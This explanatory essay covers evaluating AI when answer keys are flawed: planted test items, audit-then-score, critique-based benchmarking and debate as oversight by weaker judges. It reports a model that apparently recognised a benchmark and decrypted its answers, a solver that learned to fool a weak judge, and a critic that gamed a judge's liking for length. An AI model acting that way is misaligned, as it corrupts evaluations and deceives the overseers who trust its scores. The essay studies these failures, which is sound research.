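In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leaked answers and flawed tests. Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that GPT-5.2 solved one problem by adding a parameter whose name appeared nowhere in the instructions, because it had memorized the name from a later version of the software. The article also reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models repeatedly failed and found 59.4% of them faulty, including some with tests that checked for features the problem had never requested. Leaks had therefore raised scores and faulty tests had lowered them, by amounts that could not be determined from the total score.

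Faulty answer keys are common enough that evaluators should look for them. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed several more benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. Four others lacked enough published information for a verdict.

A capable agent may also work out that it is taking a test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find online. According to Huxiu, Claude Opus 4.6 ran hundreds of searches in 12 languages for one of these facts without finding a reliable answer. It then considered whether the question came from a benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 BrowseComp questions. LIGO's analysts could have looked up the injections just as easily, but had agreed not to.

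Researchers can ask a model whether it already knows a supposedly hidden answer, but the result may be ambiguous. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* also used papers the models were not meant to have seen. One apparent sign of memorisation involved the surname Wang, which is so common that a model could have guessed it, and the researchers agreed that their check "was not great".

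### Testing the people who check

Planted items can also show how far to trust a human judge. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used them to test experts checking long research reports written by AI. The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health, and all had published in their specialties. Each student wrote six research questions, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, and a quarter of the items the students judged were planted. The students knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

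To make false claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports to imitate mistakes that AI systems had made, such as dropping a qualification or citing the wrong source. For true claims, they chose narrow statements and confirmed them against the cited source. Working alone, the experts judged only 87 of the 143 planted claims correctly (60.8%). About a month after the audits, the researchers showed the experts the answers and explained how they had constructed the claims, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the answers. Errors in the answer key are therefore unlikely to explain the low score.

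But 60.8% is not an estimate of how often the experts were right about ordinary claims. The researchers had made 120 of the 143 planted claims false, or 84%, whereas only 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84% on the planted ones. Suppose the experts accepted 90% of true claims and caught 55% of false ones:

planted claims: 0.16 × 0.90 + 0.84 × 0.55 = 61%

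ordinary claims: 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.55 = 81%

With these invented rates, the experts would be right about four-fifths of ordinary claims but would miss nearly half of the false ones. An examiner should therefore report the results for true and false items separately. The sample was also small, because the planted claims came from 15 reports, which is only five experts at three reports each.

### Correcting the key before scoring

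Huang and colleagues concluded that the experts' first judgments were too unreliable to serve as a fixed answer key for scoring AI fact-checkers. They propose a procedure called *audit-then-score*, which treats those judgments as a provisional key. An AI fact-checker judges the same claims and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the key. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing answer and changes the key if the fact-checker's case is stronger. The fact-checker then receives a score based on the revised key.

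The experts served as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger fact-checker each time. The key's accuracy on planted claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The researchers could tell that the revisions were improvements because they already knew the right answers to these claims. The first audit went as follows:

| Before the audit | Planted claims | Expert right after the audit |
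|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most of the AI's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones, so they ended up more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had judged wrongly. If the expert and the AI make the same mistake, there is no dispute to audit, and the error stays in the answer key until a better fact-checker challenges it.

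The procedure also lets a fact-checker influence the key that determines its score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could adapt the key to the habits of the AI systems that propose them, and they plan a new expert review whenever the changes exceed 5% of the answers. The 90.9% may not carry over to new claims, since the experts had reconsidered the claims behind that figure up to three times with an AI's arguments available. The three audits took about half as much expert time in total as the first pass, because the experts revisited fewer claims in each round.

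### What 18 out of 20 is worth

The AI system in the archive example matched the historian on 18 of 20 letters. Even if those letters were a random sample, 20 is a small number. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of accuracies reasonably consistent with a result:

95% interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share correct (0.9), *n* is the number of planted items (20) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from 70% to 97%. The system would be expected to misread about 54 of the other 180 letters if its accuracy were 70%, and about 5 if it were 97%. A system that reads 70% of such letters correctly would get 18 or more out of 20 right about 3.5% of the time.

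| Planted items correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

The formula accounts only for chance in the examiner's choice of letters. If the historian had solved 500 easy letters from a much larger archive, the interval would be narrow but might not include the system's accuracy on the difficult ones. Twenty letters chosen at random, with a specialist paid to solve every one, could be a better guide.

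## Can people who lack the expertise find the errors?

Paying specialists to solve every test problem is expensive, and for the hardest problems there may be no specialist to hire. Checking one alleged error is often much easier. Suppose an AI system writes a 50-page proof that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. Few people could follow the proof, and the formula does give a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39. But if a critic points to *n* = 40, anyone with a calculator can confirm that the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This shows that the proof is wrong, even if nobody has found the mistake in it.

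Checking one error is also easier than checking a whole answer when a program fails on a particular input or a report misquotes a source. A confirmed error proves that an answer is wrong, but a lack of confirmed errors doesn't prove that it is right, because the answer may not have been checked properly.

### Correct until somebody finds a mistake

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, built a test of AI systems on this asymmetry and called it *Critique-Resilient Benchmarking*. It counts an answer as correct if it survives another model's attempt to name a specific error that a judge can confirm. Each contest has four steps:

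1. One model writes a question and answers it.
2. A second model may challenge the question as ambiguous, or the author's own answer as wrong. If the challenge succeeds, the organisers discard the question, so a model can't win by asking something unanswerable.
3. The second model answers the question. The author either accepts the answer or names a flaw, which can be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
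4. The two models argue about the flaw for up to five turns each, and the models not involved vote on whether it is real. A unanimous vote settles the matter. Otherwise a person decides.

In one published example, an answer about mathematical operators mistakenly called the Hilbert–Schmidt norm the trace norm, which is a different measure of an operator's size. A judge can check this against a textbook definition without following the rest of the answer. Even so, GPT-3.5, acting as judge, voted against the critic while giving reasons that supported it.

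The scoring resembles the Elo system in chess, except that models play against questions:

chance that an answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β* − *α* − *δ*))

Here *β* is the answering model's strength, *α* is the usual difficulty of the author's questions, and *δ* is how much harder this question is than the author's others. If *β* is 2, *α* is 1 and *δ* is 0, the answer has a 73% chance of surviving. Raising *δ* to 1.5 lowers the chance to 38%. A program finds the values that best fit all the results, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard.

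Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on questions from 44 areas of mathematics. After they discarded faulty questions, 1,897 results remained, and the answering model won 1,226 of them. The scores correctly predicted 92% of the results on questions that weren't used to calculate them, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result.

The models' ranking also had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with their rankings on three mathematics competitions with known answers. Most of that correlation could come from separating strong models from weak ones, since four of the models scored above 80% on those competitions and the other four below 30%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would get a correlation of about 0.76 on average.

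The experiment is also weak evidence about judges who lack expertise. The people who settled disputes had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool and skip questions beyond their competence. When Marro and colleagues replaced them with each of the models as final judge, the rankings hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5. But people had decided only 61 disputes in the main experiment, 44 of them about answers, so even a poor substitute had few chances to change the rankings.

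### What surviving criticism is worth

Of the 1,226 winning answers, 1,201 (98%) won without being judged, because the question's author raised no objection. Each answer had only that one critic, and some of the critics were weak. GPT-3.5 wrote an acceptable question in only 8 of the 44 areas, so its failure to object to a much stronger model's answer is little evidence that the answer was correct.

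How much survival proves depends on how many wrong answers the critics expose. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and critics never persuade a judge of an error that isn't there:

| Wrong answers that critics expose | Surviving answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |

An evaluator can estimate the figure in the left column by planting errors, provided they are as hard to spot as real ones. Mathematicians could also check a random sample of the 1,201 unchallenged answers, which would show directly how many errors were missed.

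### Two advocates and one judge

In a *debate*, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

Many early debate experiments used questions about a long text that the judge could not see, although the debaters could show the judge short, verified quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when evidence was hidden in this way. Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, found weak effects or none when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says more specifically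 that, without hidden information, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. It also mentions mostly negative results from an experiment in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code.

This pattern makes sense if debate works mainly by giving the judge something to check. A verified quotation is much more useful to a judge who can't see the text than to one who can.

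Some of the early successes also depended on a weak baseline. Researchers often compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed such a consultant would be right only half the time.

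Elasky and colleagues used a fairer baseline, in which the consultant argued for its own answer. Their debates added a critic that could agree or disagree. They tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

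Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Where it failed, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own than it did without a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of those from consultancies but only 16% to 31% of those from debates. Rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

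### Can debate help people?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Each judge chose between two answers, read a debate of at most 600 words, and chose again:

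| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who questioned a single consultant did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

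The human result is encouraging but modest. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and people who guessed would get 53 or more about 9% of the time. The low starting point also makes the gain look larger. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so participants who were only confused into guessing would still have improved, on average, from 41% to 50%. The evidence is stronger when the people who read a debate before a group discussion are included. Accuracy across both groups was 61%, which guessing is very unlikely to produce.

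People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, more often than less confident people, but only 28% of judgments had ratings that high. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy reached 65%. Group discussion after the debate did not help.

The results for model judges are weaker evidence about judges who lack expertise, because most of the models could already answer most of the questions. Gemma, which could answer the fewest beforehand of the four models in the table, did no better than guessing after the debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative presentation shifted human judges' verdicts towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

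### Testing a judge without an answer key

Evaluators who use models as judges need to know which ones to trust. de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a *No-Data Algorithm* for deciding this without labelled examples. The algorithm assumes that a known list of criteria and a rule for combining them determine the correct label. For example, a chatbot's reply might be acceptable only if it is in West Frisian, is grammatical and follows the user's instructions.

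The model under test labels a reply, then produces a second, similar example that should give the same result on every criterion. A verifier picks one of two checks at random. One compares the two examples' results on each criterion. The other tests whether the examples' parts also match, including on each component of a compound criterion. The model must commit to its example before it learns which check it will face, so a model that can prepare for only one should eventually fail.

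According to de Wynter's proof, an incompetent model survives *r* rounds with probability (1/4)^*r*, which is 1.6% for three rounds. This seems too low, because a model that has prepared for one of the checks will face that check half the time. Its chance of surviving should therefore be at least (1/2)^*r*, or 12.5% for three rounds. The proof also assumes that only a competent model can produce a matching example, but a light paraphrase of the original reply might match on every criterion even if the model could not judge the reply's quality.

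De Wynter tested the algorithm on strings of ones and zeros and on West Frisian replies that native speakers had labelled. Those labels make it possible to compare how often each model passed with how accurate it was:

| Model under test | Accuracy of its labels | Cases in which it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (a simple classifier), strings | 62% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, strings | 99.8% | 81% |
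| GPT-4.1, West Frisian, right criteria | 76% | 86–88% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian, wrong criteria | 52% | about 1% |

The algorithm easily caught GPT-4.1 using the wrong criteria, such as whether the reply was in Dutch. But the decision tree, whose labels were not much better than guesses, passed every time, more often than the almost perfect o3-mini. De Wynter explains that the part of the system that produced the tree's matching examples could always satisfy the verifier. A low pass rate is therefore a useful warning, but a high one is weak evidence that the labels are right.

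The guarantee does not cover the criteria themselves or mistakes by the verifier. If the criteria leave out something important, a model can pass while ignoring it, and de Wynter warns that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". GPT-4.1 played both roles in the West Frisian test, so it could have made the same grammar mistake in each. De Wynter also chose the instructions for that test by finding which worked best on labelled examples, a step that isn't possible in a language with no labels.

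### When nobody raises the right objection

A critic that shares the author's blind spots will miss the same errors, and language models have many blind spots in common. Marro and colleagues reply that their standard is explicitly relative to the critics available, and that a better critic can overturn an accepted answer later. They add that ordinary benchmarks are imperfect too. This is a reasonable defence of using the method to rank models, since some undetected errors may not change the order much, but it is a weaker defence of relying on a particular answer now.

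Even a simple objection may take expertise to think of. For example, an outsider can follow the specialists' argument about the protein YrhB, but probably would not have known to look for bacteria that have the protein and cannot carry out the predicted reaction. AI critics are meant to supply the specialist knowledge so that people only have to check the objections.

Some errors are also hard to locate. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and a critic can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step fails. If the critic has to pick one, it will almost certainly pick a sound step and lose. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Marro and colleagues deal with part of the problem by letting a critic win if the answer leaves out steps needed to check it, but the false step can still be hard to find when every step is included. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen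 and colleagues proposed *prover–estimator debate*, which is intended to reduce the risk of obfuscated arguments.

Other faults do not belong to any one step. For example, a research plan may overlook another explanation for its expected result. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could turn such weaknesses into smaller claims that a judge can assess. They have tested debate only on code and logic, where a program can confirm the answer.

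Critics also need a reason to look for errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution by voting eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

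When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when it was trained with an answer key.

But rewarding a critic whenever the judge rejects a solution also rewards it for attacking correct ones. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a real error clearly enough for the judge to recognise it.
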